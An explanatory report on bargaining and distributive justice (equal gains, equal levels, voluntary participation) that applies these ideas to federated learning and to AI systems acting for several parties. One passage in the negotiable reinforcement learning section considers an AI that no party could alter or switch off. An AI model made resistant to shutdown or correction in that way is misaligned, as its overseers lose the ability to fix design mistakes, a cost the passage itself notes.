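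The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 have been presented as examples of equal gains. The Good Friday Agreement combines seats in proportion to votes with a requirement that important decisions win majorities among both unionists and nationalists. The Antarctic Treaty suspended territorial claims and promoted joint research. Both gave every side something, which fits the participation condition, but nobody measured the gains on a common scale and found them equal. Another example is a 2005 agreement between China, the Philippines and Vietnam on joint oil exploration, which a Philippine court voided in 2023. A state's consent can therefore depend on its courts as well as on the government that signed.

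## Whether the power to refuse justifies a larger share

A rule can be unworkable without being unfair. The first party in the main example can refuse 50, but 50 may still be its just share, much as a tax that nobody can collect may still be just. Concluding that a split of 75 and 25 is also fair therefore requires a further premise about justice.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) also says that an arrangement can be a stable equilibrium without being right. His example is a "balance of hatred and hostility" in which each side thinks any feasible change would make things worse. Binmore agrees with critics that Nash's solution has no merit as an ethical concept, because it excludes the comparisons between people that ethical decisions require. He uses it only to predict what self-interested bargainers will get.

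### Nozick's challenge to Rawls

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) distinguishes two questions of justice: how people should divide everything they produce together, and how they should divide only the surplus over what they would have produced alone. He thinks Rawls is asking about the total, and that people about to cooperate would not agree to see the problem that way.

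His target is Rawls's difference principle, which requires a society's institutions to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The challenge has four steps:

1. The better endowed and the worse endowed both gain by cooperating with each other.
2. Under the difference principle, the worse endowed in effect offer to cooperate only if they get as much as possible.
3. The better endowed could make the same offer in reverse.
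4. If the reversed offer is outrageous, the original offer needs a defence that would not work equally well for both.

In the main example, if each party must get at least its fallback, the possible divisions range from 60 and 40, which is best for the second party, to 90 and 10, which is best for the first. Equal gains gives 75 and 25, halfway between them. Someone could therefore turn Nozick's challenge into an argument for equal gains, but that argument would appeal to symmetry, not to anyone's power to refuse. Nozick doesn't make this argument. He thinks a division is just if people freely agree to it and are entitled to what they bring, so he could accept either extreme or anything in between.

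Rawls says that without social cooperation nobody could have a satisfactory life. If so, everyone's fallback is small, and equal gains and equal levels give nearly the same result. With fallbacks of 6 and 1 and a total of 100, equal gains gives 52.5 and 47.5. Nozick replies that the fallback should be cooperation within each group rather than solitude, because the better endowed could still cooperate among themselves if general cooperation failed, and so could the worse endowed. He suspects that the worse endowed gain more from dealing with the other group, which includes inventors and people with new ideas about production. But he does not estimate the gains, and the comparison would depend on how well the better endowed could manage with only one another's labour.

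### Rawls's answer

Rawls defends the difference principle by arguing that the better and worse endowed are not in symmetrical positions, because the better endowed have already been lucky. Nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society, so the better endowed had no prior claim to further benefits. Treating their gains as important in themselves would "favor the more fortunate twice over".

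Rawls doesn't deny that people have a right to their own talents. He also thinks a just society must give people the rewards it has promised. But these promises depend on the society's rules, so they cannot determine which rules it should have.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) starts from equal division and allows departures only if they benefit everyone. In effect, he replaces the parties' fallbacks with an equal split. If the total in the main example is fixed at 100, each party gets 50. If giving the first party 70 would raise the total to 125, leaving 55 for the second, Rawls would allow the inequality. Nozick could object that this baseline assumes the equality that Rawls needs to defend. Rawls's answer is that equal division is the only natural starting point for free and equal citizens, none of whom has a prior claim to more.

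Rawls also rejects bargaining power as a basis for justice in general, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He criticises the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of a case in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each spoils the other's music when both play. Matthew would rather have both play than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise. This gives Matthew a threat advantage, so Braithwaite allots him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's method would entitle him to play as often as he liked. He concludes that a theory of bargaining cannot explain fairness unless it starts from a morally acceptable position.

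But Matthew's power comes from the harm he can do to Luke, whereas the first party in the main example only has to walk away. The case of Matthew and Luke is therefore a good objection to baselines that include threats, but a weaker objection to measuring equal gains from what each party can honestly earn alone. To reject that baseline too, Rawls needs his claim that people do not deserve the advantages of their talents.

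### Stability from the point of view of the worst off

Rawls also argues from stability, but his argument protects the worst off. People in the original position don't know their own place in society and cannot change their choice later, so they must not agree to anything they might be unable to live with. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. A principle that maximises total or average welfare could require people who are already badly off to accept even less, for their whole lives, so that others can have more. Rawls thinks people could not promise in good faith to accept this.

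Rawls later described two ways the strains of commitment can become excessive. The worst off may become resentful and ready for violent protest, or they may withdraw from public life and stop caring about its principles. A minimum income that covers basic needs can prevent the first reaction, but Rawls doubts that it can prevent the second. He wants the worst off to see that other people's advantages also benefit them.

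Rawls means a different kind of stability from the one in the participation argument. For him, a conception of justice is stable if people who grow up under it come to support it for its own sake. He thinks cooperation would quickly break down if many people always acted strategically.

Rawls recognises that the better off are the most likely to want to renegotiate. He gives three reasons they might not. They regard themselves and others as equal citizens who owe each other fair terms, they know that they have already benefited from good luck, and they value the trust that develops when nobody keeps exploiting changes in bargaining power. These motives are plausible in a society that has long taught its principles, but they would do less to persuade a firm or state deciding whether to join an arrangement with strangers.

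Rawls says that if the better off break the rules, they do so because their power tempts them, not because the rules are too demanding. On this view, a refusal is not evidence that the terms were unfair. He even suggests that the difference principle may already allow too much inequality for stability, so the need for stability can support more equality as well as less.

### Bargains that begin with coercion

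Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, derives justice from bargaining between self-interested people, but he excludes from the starting point anything they gained by making others worse off. He rejects James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would have if they did not cooperate, because some of them may have gained it by force. He also rejects John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the outcome in which both sides carry out their threats.

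Gauthier calls this condition the proviso and takes it from Nozick's interpretation of John Locke. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* (1990) that it forbids worsening another person's situation except to avoid worsening one's own, but does not require anyone to improve another's situation. You have made me worse off if my situation is worse than I could have expected in your absence.

This condition could simply be a moral judgement, but Gauthier also argues that lasting agreement requires it:

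1. Without force, people keep an agreement only if they still have a reason to do so after signing.
2. An agreement that starts from coercion pays one side to stop coercing the other.
3. Once the coercion has stopped, its victims have no reason to keep paying.
4. An agreement can therefore last without force only if its baseline excludes the effects of coercion.

He illustrates the argument with a story about masters and slaves. The masters realise that both sides would gain if the slaves served voluntarily and nobody had to pay for force. They free the slaves on these terms, but the freed slaves soon see no reason to go on serving.

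Suppose a master gets 60 under slavery and a slave gets 10, and the two could produce 100 without guards and chains. Equal gains over slavery would give the master 75 and the slave 25, which both prefer to slavery. But if the freed slave could earn 35 by working alone, he would leave once the guards were gone. If the master could also earn 35 alone, equal gains over what they could earn alone would give each of them 50, and neither would do better by leaving.

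However, the story depends on the masters giving up their power to coerce. If a master could easily call the guards back, the freed slave would compare 25 with 10 and keep serving. Actual slave societies lasted for generations. A master who foresees that the freed slave will leave also has a reason not to free anyone, since the stable agreement is worth 50 to him and slavery 60. The slave's promise to keep serving has the same weakness as a rising state's promise of restraint.

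The participation condition therefore works against Gauthier, because when it is applied to what the master has now, it rules out the division that would last after emancipation. Using the uncoerced baseline instead requires saying that the master has no right to the 60, which is a judgement about justice.

### Koons's criticism

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, considers another defense of Gauthier's baseline on grounds of stability. If people's shares depend on how they would fare in a lawless state of nature, they have a reason to prey on each other to improve their position. In Koons's example, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other and 2 each if both do. If only one does, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both end up with 2. If the baseline ignores the effects of coercion, preying brings no advantage, and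 both can get 3.

Koons finds a flaw in this argument. A society could base shares on an imaginary lawless state that reflects people's natural strengths and weaknesses but not their investment in attack or defence. Preying on others would then bring no advantage, but the strong would still get more. Stability can be a reason not to reward investment in threats, as a baseline fixed at an earlier date does, without being a reason to ignore strength.

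Koons treats the choice of a standard of fairness as a coordination problem. Suppose people cooperate only on terms that meet a shared standard, and only with others who do the same. Anyone who demands more or settles for less then loses partners, so any of many different standards could last if everyone adopted it. A standard that gives someone very little is more likely to drive that person away, but an arbitrary standard can also persist for historical reasons.

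What people can claim depends on numbers as well as strength. Suppose one person is strong but unproductive and two others are weaker but productive. If the strong person's demands would leave the other two worse off than they would be without him, they can join forces and exclude him. This limits what the strong can claim, but groups can also exclude people unfairly.

In another of Koons's examples, three people can choose a scheme that gives them 2 each or one that gives two of them 3 each and the third 1.5. If they bargain separately, a version of Gauthier's rule selects the equal scheme. If those two first commit to bargaining as a bloc, they can point to what they would achieve without the third person, and the same rule selects the unequal scheme. Koons describes this as a model of the tyranny of the majority. Organising gives the two a better fallback but doesn't change what any of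 the three deserves or needs.

### Paying a ransom

G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, uses the example of a kidnapper to show that people can have good reason to make a payment that isn't just. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will not return unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. The conclusion may be correct, but the argument doesn't justify the kidnapper, who makes the second premise true. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a blog post on Cohen's argument, points out that a general policy of paying ransoms may even be prudent, but that doesn't make the ransoms just.

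The example also shows that equal gains can produce an unfair result. Suppose the parents would pay up to 100,000 dollars, and the kidnapper gains nothing by keeping the child. The participation condition allows any ransom up to 100,000 dollars, and equal gains sets it at 50,000. The fact that both sides gain equally does not make this ransom fair. Gauthier's proviso avoids this result by comparing the parents' situation with what it would have been without the kidnapper, which makes the fair ransom zero.

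Cohen criticizes the incentives argument for inequality, which holds that talented people should earn more because they will then produce more, and this benefits the worst off. Cohen asks why they will not produce as much for less. If they could but refuse to, their own choice makes the inequality necessary. People who sincerely accepted the difference principle would not make that choice. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a philosopher recalls suggesting to Cohen that the difference principle is only a compromise with injustice, and says Cohen agreed.

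In the main example, this reasoning can justify paying the first party 60 if that party won't cooperate for less, but it doesn't show that 60 is a just share. It also gives no reason to pay 75 if the party would agree to 61 and work just as hard.

A defender of equal gains can reply that refusing to cooperate is very different from kidnapping. A surgeon who stays at home leaves patients no worse off than they would be without a surgeon, while a kidnapper takes the child away. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* adds another reply.

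As noted in that 2017 article, a community may offer higher pay to encourage useful work even if no one demands it. This can justify some unequal pay, but it doesn't support the participation argument, which justifies a party's larger share by what that party would do without it.

### What the welfare figures leave out

The economist John Roemer argued in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986) that bargaining theory discards information needed to judge whether a division is just. The theory uses the welfare levels the parties could reach and what each would get without an agreement, but leaves out what goods they are dividing, what they need, what rights they have and how they came to be in their positions.

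The first party's fallback of 60 might come from savings or from stolen goods, and the second party might have only 10 because of an illness or because it prefers leisure. Splitting the gains equally gives them 75 and 25 in every case, because the figures are the same. Most people would want to know how the fallbacks arose before deciding whether that division was fair.

Roemer's objection does not support equal levels, which uses even less information because it also ignores the fallbacks. One can answer the objection by adding facts about how each party got its fallback, as Nozick and Gauthier do in different ways. But then any justification for a larger share comes from those facts, and the power to refuse is at most evidence of them.

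### Claims to what people already have

The best defence of equal gains over equal levels is that people often have a legitimate claim to their fallback. Nozick imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who work alone on separate islands for two years and then learn of each other by radio. The one with the least might ask the others for help because he is in need or because his island is the poorest. Nozick thinks each is entitled to what he has produced and that taking it would be unjust.

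If that is right, the first party in the main example has a claim to its 60 before it cooperates with anyone. An equal split would take 10 of that for the other party's benefit. If someone imposed the split after the first party refused, the first party would lose the 10 without having consented. The kidnapper cannot make a similar complaint about a ransom of zero, because he never had a claim to the child.

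Even Nozick limits what people may demand for the use of what they own. His test is whether their ownership makes others worse off than a certain baseline, not how badly others need the thing. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if all the other water holes dried up by accident. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials may refuse to sell except on their own terms, because others are no worse off than they would have been without the drug. Rawls would limit property claims further, since he thinks they depend on rules that must themselves be just.

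A claim to the fallback also does not settle how to divide the surplus. The first party may own its 60 and the second its 10, but neither already owns the 30 they would produce together. One reason to split the 30 equally is that both parties are needed to produce it. But the second party is much worse off, which is a reason to give it more. Either division would respect what the parties already own.

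Consent cannot settle how to divide the surplus either, since the second party might accept even 89 and 11 if it could get nothing better. Rawls holds that accepting an arrangement creates an obligation only if the arrangement is just, because otherwise people could bind themselves to unjust institutions under pressure. If he is right, we must know whether the terms are just before we can say that consent makes them binding.

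The objection to forcing people into an arrangement is still serious, but it applies to equal levels only when someone would end up below a fallback they have a legitimate claim to. A division of 60 and 40 takes nothing from the first party, which is free to refuse it.

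## Machine learning projects whose contributors can leave

A hospital that wants to predict how well a procedure works can train a model on its own patients' records or build one with other hospitals. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the model parameters to a coordinator, which combines them. A hospital's fallback is the model it would train alone. Researchers can calculate that model's error in simple cases and measure it in others, so they can check whether a joint project meets the participation condition.

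### When a shared model beats training alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study parties that each want to estimate an average, such as the mean recovery time of a hospital's own patients. More data make an estimate less noisy, but other hospitals' patients may differ from one's own, so their data can also bias it. Party $j$ has $n_j$ samples out of a total of $N$. The average noise in a sample is $\mu_e$, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the parties' true averages differ. The party's expected squared error is

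$$\text{alone: } \; \frac{\mu_e}{n_j} \qquad\qquad \text{together: } \; \frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i^2 + (N-n_j)^2}{N^2}.$$

The second formula applies to a single shared model that weights each party's estimate by its number of samples. Its first term shrinks as the group's data grow. Its second term is the error from relying on other parties' data, and it is largest for the party that contributed least.

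When all parties have the same number of samples, they do best in one large group if that number is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ and alone if it is above. With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the threshold is 10. Three parties with 5 samples each would reduce their error from 2 to 1.3 by joining together, while three parties with 25 samples each would raise theirs from 0.4 to 0.8.

The next table gives the errors when A and B have 5 samples each and C has 25.

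| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A and B together | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B and C together | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would leave the three-party model because it does slightly better alone. It would share a model with just B, but B prefers to work with A. The only stable arrangement is for A and B to share a model without C. A and B lose nothing when C is absent, since C's data would dominate a model of all three.

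### A large and a small contributor

In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) consider a party with 6 samples and another with 20, 30 or 40. The table lists the small party's error first. The last column uses their formula for personalised models, in which each party chooses its own weights for combining the estimates.

| Large party's samples | Alone | One shared model | Personalised models |
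|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 and 0.500 | 1.57 and 0.491 | 1.00 and 0.440 |
| 30 | 1.67 and 0.333 | 1.67 and 0.333 | 0.97 and 0.306 |
| 40 | 1.67 and 0.250 | 1.73 and 0.251 | 0.96 and 0.234 |

Two parties never disagree about whether to share a single model. If $n_s$ and $n_\ell$ are the small and large party's samples, the error formulas imply that each gains exactly when

$$\frac{2\,n_s n_\ell}{n_s+n_\ell} < \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma^2}.$$

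The left side is 9.2 in the first row, so both parties gain. It is 10 in the second row, where neither gains nor loses, and 10.4 in the third, where both lose. The participation condition therefore determines only whether they cooperate, because the averaging method already fixes how they divide the benefit. The small party's gain is $(n_\ell/n_s)^2$ times the large party's. In the first row the gains are 0.099 and 0.009, so neither party has a reason to refuse even though the gains are far from equal.

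Participation does limit one kind of inequality. When parties train alone, their errors are inversely proportional to their numbers of samples, so a party with 6 samples has 20/6, or 3.33, times the error of a party with 20. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if a single shared model leaves nobody worse off than training alone, the ratio of the small party's error to the large party's cannot exceed the ratio when they train alone. In the first row the ratio is 3.19, below the limit of 3.33. In the third row it is 6.89, above the limit of 6.67, and both parties would leave.

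This theorem depends partly on the averaging method. If another method could cut both errors in the first row by 0.3, to 1.37 and 0.20, both parties would agree to it and gain equally, but the ratio of their errors would rise from 3.3 to 6.8.

Donahue and Kleinberg also prove a limit on how much the parties' errors can differ, which holds even in groups that some members would rather leave. If the largest party has at most $c$ times $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ samples, no party's error is more than $2c+1$ times another's. When the largest party has 20 samples, $c$ is 2 and the limit is 5.

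With personalised models, a party can give the others' estimates no weight, so it never loses by joining. The pair with 6 and 40 samples, who would both reject a shared model, can then cooperate. Each party gets the best model it can make from everyone's estimates, and its gain does not reduce the other's. Under strictly equal gains, the small party in the first row could gain only 0.06, the most the large party can gain. Its error would then be 1.61 instead of 1.00, with no benefit to anyone. A rule that maximises the smallest gain and then the next smallest avoids this waste, but it leaves the gains unequal. Equal errors would drive the large party away, because the small party's error cannot fall below 1.00 and the large party's is 0.50 alone.

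A simpler form of personalisation, in which each party blends the shared model with its own, also gives no single party a reason to leave, but a group of parties may still do better by leaving together. When three parties have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300, the three small parties have errors of 0.280 in the full group and 0.278 without the large party.

Donahue and Kleinberg describe these patterns without recommending one. They suggest that equal errors may be a reasonable goal if a hospital has little data because it is poor, and proportional errors if it has made less effort to collect data. The participation condition is the same for both hospitals because they have the same fallback.

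### Sharing the cost of collecting data

The parties may instead want to estimate the same quantities but face different costs of collecting data. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines each party's penalty as its expected squared error plus its collection costs. With one quantity to estimate, a party that works alone and pays $c$ per sample minimizes its penalty by collecting $s/\sqrt{c}$ samples, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a sample. Its penalty is then $2s\sqrt{c}$.

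In their example, $s$ is 10 and three parties pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample. If the parties cooperate, each receives the average of the pooled data. This report adds the equal-gains row to their comparison, calculated from the same formulas.

| Division of the work | Samples collected | Penalties | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 55, 39 and 32 | 3.63, 5.14 and 6.32 | 15.1 |
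| Lowest total | 95, 0 and 0 | 4.19, 1.05 and 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Lowest total that nobody would refuse | 71, 7 and 0 | 3.63, 1.72 and 1.28 | 6.6 |
| Nash's solution | 35, 23 and 16 | 2.50, 2.89 and 2.92 | 8.3 |
| Equal levels | 41, 21 and 14 | 2.69 each | 8.1 |
| Equal gains | 14, 30 and 31 | 1.79, 3.29 and 4.48 | 9.6 |

The lowest total requires the first party to do all the work, which leaves it worse off than it would be on its own. The four divisions below it in the table all meet the participation condition, although the first party gains nothing from one of them. Clinton and colleagues use "egalitarian" for the equal-levels row, not for equal gains.

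Under equal gains, the party with the most expensive data collects the most. That party would be worst off alone, so it benefits most from pooling, and only collecting more data can bring its gain down to the level of the others'. The total penalty is therefore higher than under any of the other cooperative divisions.

In this model, equal levels never violates the participation condition, whatever the costs. Suppose every party spends as much on data as the party with the lowest penalty would spend alone. That party then has its own data plus everyone else's, at no extra cost. The others have the same estimate and the same expenses, so all the penalties are equal and lower than anyone's fallback. The best equal division is at least this good. In the main example, the first party loses under equal levels because it has to hand over money. Data can be copied, so the best-placed party here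 can help the others without giving up its own estimate.

This assumes that every party does the agreed work. A party could instead collect no data, submit invented numbers, and subtract their effect from the average it receives. Clinton and colleagues design a procedure that compares each party's data with the others'. The larger the discrepancy, the more noise the procedure adds to what that party receives. Honest work is then an equilibrium that leaves no party worse off than it would be working alone.

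The designer can target any division that passes the participation condition. Under a further condition, which the example meets, each party's penalty is at most eight times its target. This guarantee is loose, since eight times 2.69 is 21.5, far above every fallback in the table. It also leaves the choice of target open, so the need for enforcement doesn't determine the sharing rule either.

The procedure protects a party only if the others follow the plan. Clinton and colleagues prove that if it protected a party whatever the others did, that party's penalty would be at least half of what it is alone, however many parties joined. A participation guarantee that strong would therefore remove much of the benefit that the parties wanted to share.

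When contributors share revenue, the requirement that each takes part voluntarily again leaves a range of possible deals. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for one industry. Because the specialist can walk away, it gets a share of the revenue even if one firm's costs are much higher than the other's. For a broad class of cases, the efficient deals that both firms would accept form an interval between the developer's preferred revenue share and the specialist's. Laufer and colleagues treat bargaining solutions as normative proposals for choosing a deal within that interval. In their model, both firms usually get nothing without a deal, so equal gains usually coincide with equal levels.

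### Leaving during training

A finished model may be worth having even if it performed poorly for most of its training. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) compares each participant's payoff in every round of training with the accuracy it could reach alone. Under an existing payment scheme, between 79% and 100% of participants had accumulated a loss by round 200.

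The obvious remedy, cutting a participant's contribution whenever its accumulated loss would exceed a set tolerance, can make training collapse. An untrained shared model is worse than a finished local one, so everyone starts with losses. Participants reach their limits and stop contributing, and the model never becomes good enough to offset their losses. Training collapsed in 56 of 57 runs with small tolerances. Meghrazi and colleagues prove that collapse is very likely if the tolerance is less than twice the shortfall in each early round and the early phase lasts long enough.

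The solution suspends the limit for an announced period at the start and lets each participant adapt the model's last layer to its own data. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, with very different data for each participant, participants did at least as well as they would have alone 88% of the time after that period, compared with 14% over the same rounds without the changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the solution reached only 43% with similarly uneven data. Some participants there already had perfect accuracy alone, so the project could not improve their accuracy.

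The comparison exaggerates the temptation to leave. It assumes a participant has a fully trained local model from the first round and leaves out the resources needed to train it. Someone who left at round 20 would have to supply those resources and wait for the model to train.

These results assume a sharing rule instead of deriving one. Meghrazi and colleagues adopt a payment scheme designed to maximise a measure of overall welfare, and their guarantee assumes that its final outcome is better for every participant than training alone. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) likewise combines target weights for the participants with a minimum threshold for each. It also examines the effect of inflated thresholds, which matter for the same reason that exaggerated fallbacks matter in bargaining.

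### Groups that share one predictor

*Maximin Relative Improvement* applies bargaining theory to groups of people who are subject to the same model, such as white and non-white workers whose incomes it predicts. The fallback is a baseline that ignores all information about individuals and predicts the average income for everyone. For group $g$, let $b_g$ be the error of this baseline, $e_g$ the error of the shared model, and $m_g$ the error of the best model for that group alone. The group's relative improvement is

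$$\frac{b_g - e_g}{b_g - m_g}.$$

The objective is to maximize the smallest relative improvement. With two groups, this gives both the same fraction of their possible improvement, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

Maximising the worst group's level would minimise the highest group error, regardless of the baseline. The choice of model could then depend entirely on a group whose incomes are hard to predict, even if no model would help that group much. Equal absolute gains would reduce both groups' errors by the same amount.

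In 2018 American Community Survey data from North Dakota, using age to make predictions can reduce error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. If the possible reductions are 10 and 1, equal absolute gains cannot exceed 1, so non-white workers get at most a tenth of their possible improvement. Maximin relative improvement gives both groups 57% of theirs. Minimising the largest shortfall from a group's own best model gives non-white workers 82% and white workers −74%. White workers would then be better off with the simple average, so this approach fails the participation condition.

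Such differences between groups are common. In tests of 400 combinations of state, division by sex or race, and a single predictor such as age or education, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of cases, and the two were within a factor of 1.25 in only 27%. Using four predictors together narrowed the gap but didn't always close it. In North Dakota, white workers' possible improvement was still only 0.32 times that of non-white workers.

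If the baseline is one of the available models, neither maximin relative improvement nor equal absolute gains leaves any group worse off than the baseline, so voluntary participation gives no reason to prefer relative gains to absolute ones. *Maximin Relative Improvement* favours relative gains because of the axioms they satisfy, mainly scale invariance, and recommends equal absolute gains to anyone who cares more about strong monotonicity.

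The baseline also differs from what a group would get by leaving. If each group could train its own best model, it would leave with $m_g$, which the formula treats as the ideal. No shared model could improve on that, and any shared model would make some group worse off unless it happened to be best for all. The paper warns against using an existing compromise model as the baseline, because a group already satisfied with it would have no incentive to bargain. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a group that can train a good model of its own. In practice, a small group may have too little data to train a good model alone, and then it faces the trade-off between noise and bias that Donahue and Kleinberg describe.

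## AI values that powerful parties must accept

An AI system may have to act for several parties who want different things, such as the governments or companies that pay for it. Pooled data can help one party without harming another, but when an AI has to choose between two parties' wishes, one party loses. Any party that can block the project, leave it or build a rival will therefore care which values the AI acts on.

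Suppose three parties could get a total of 150 from a shared system. The first is a state with a leading AI industry, which could get 60 from a system of its own. The second has a weaker industry and could get 30 from its own system. The third has no AI industry and would get nothing without the shared system.

| Arrangement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared system | 60 | 30 | 0 |
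| Equal gains | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal levels | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Constrained equal levels | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Equal levels would leave the first party 10 below its fallback, so it would build its own system. The constrained rule avoids this and gives the third party more than twice as much as equal gains does. With a small margin for the first party, the result might be 62, 44 and 44. An allocation of 120, 30 and 0 would also leave every party at least as well off as its fallback. As in the two-party example, the need for consent rules out equal levels but doesn't require equal gains.

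Equal levels could become acceptable if building separate systems is dangerous. Suppose a race between rival projects has a probability $p$ of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The first party's fallback is then worth $60(1-p)$, which is below 50 if $p$ is more than one in six. But the first party's consent depends on its own estimate of $p$. If it puts the risk at 5%, it values its fallback at 57 and refuses 50, even if everyone else thinks the risk is 50%.

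A much larger total could also remove the conflict, but only if the fallbacks did not grow with it. If the shared system produced 1,500 and separate systems were also ten times as productive, the fallbacks would be 600, 300 and 0, and the first party would again lose under equal levels. So even enormous benefits from AI would not remove the conflict unless most of them depended on cooperation.

### Bargaining over what an AI will do

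In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together. If joint ownership isn't attractive enough to both, they will probably build separate, competing systems, and the question of whose values a joint system ought to serve will be moot. Critch adds that an arms race would leave each nation less time to make its system safe.

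This is close to the first two premises of the argument from voluntary participation, but Critch does not recommend equal gains. Critch asks which policies are efficient, where a policy specifies what the AI does after any sequence of observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their welfare with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to change as the AI observes the world.

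In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 20 from an even split.

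A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. Under an efficient policy, each party's weight is proportional to

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{what the AI has observed, given what it has done}),$$

where $w_j$ is the party's starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability that its beliefs gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so Alice's weight rises to 90%. The robot gives her the whole cake whenever her weight is above two thirds, because 30 times her weight is then more than the 20 that an even split would score.

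The bet is certain to lower the total, because one party gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas an even split would give them 40 in total. Both still prefer the bet because each expects to win. Each expects to gain 7 over an even split, although they can't both be right. A rule that equalises gains by the parties' own estimates can therefore leave them very unequal.

It also matters when the parties can leave. If each could get 15 without the robot, both would accept the bet beforehand, but whoever lost would then have a reason to withdraw. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines this problem with a simulated agent that moves around a grid. One party wants it to reach the first goal and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach the second goal and believes that one move in five goes wrong.

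In a world where every move succeeds, the agent heads towards the second goal, then turns towards the first after eight successes. If the parties had started with equal weights, eight successes would have cut the second party's weight to about 14%, since $0.8^8$ is about 0.17. The second party's own estimate of its future reward stays high until the agent turns, then drops sharply. In a world where moves can fail, the agent's first move fails. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight falls to zero at once.

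Desai and colleagues recognise that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. An AI that no party could alter or switch off would prevent this, but it would also prevent the parties from correcting a mistake in its design.

Critch points out that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is efficient, so a satisfactory policy must also give each party at least its best alternative to an agreement. Choosing weights for the parties may not be enough to ensure this. In the three-party example, if welfare is transferable and the weights are equal, every division of the 150 has the same score, including 150, 0 and 0. If one party has a larger weight than the others, the highest-scoring division gives that party all 150.

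Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly so that the weights can pick out a particular division. Someone still has to decide which division to aim for. Critch also expects parties to exaggerate their alternatives to get a higher weight, the problem that van Damme and Lang found hard to solve.

### Giving nobody a reason to fight

Another approach is to choose values that nobody would want to fight over. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most people would share them.

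*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives several motives for its proposal, including to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial design. The programmers get no more say than anyone else. People may advise them on what the AI should do, but Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so advisers can't recommend putting themselves in charge and have to propose a general policy. Binmore's Adam and Eve face a similar restriction when they bargain as if they didn't know who they were.

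This restriction does not guarantee each party its fallback. If giving everyone an equal say led to equal levels in the three-party example, the first party would still lose 10. Yudkowsky addresses his argument to developers who worry that their own values may be mistaken, which makes a system built on those values less attractive to them. In the example, the first party would prefer 50 from the shared system if it saw more than a one-in-six chance that its own choice of values would make its system worthless.

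Yudkowsky sets aside projects that simply want to take over the world and those that lack this kind of caution, then asks whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He answers, "I honestly don't know". A powerful party without such doubts can still refuse.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) looks for policies that actors with very different values and interests would all have reason to support. It argues that most actors would benefit from agreeing now to share the gains from superintelligent AI, because nobody yet knows who will develop it and most actors value extra wealth less the more they already have. A similar argument applies to power, since most people would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

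This argument depends on the parties not knowing their positions, as in the earlier example of an agreement before a coin toss, so it weakens as a leader emerges. Bostrom and colleagues also want a reasonable degree of continuity, partly so that the transition doesn't reshuffle or concentrate wealth and power more than necessary. That gives some protection to parties who are already well placed, which is compatible with equal gains but also with the constrained rule.

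### Owners who want an AI on their side

Individual buyers can refuse an AI too. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines a household robot that leaves its hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in another country need help more urgently. Russell expects nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. For people to buy it, the robot would need some loyalty to its owner.

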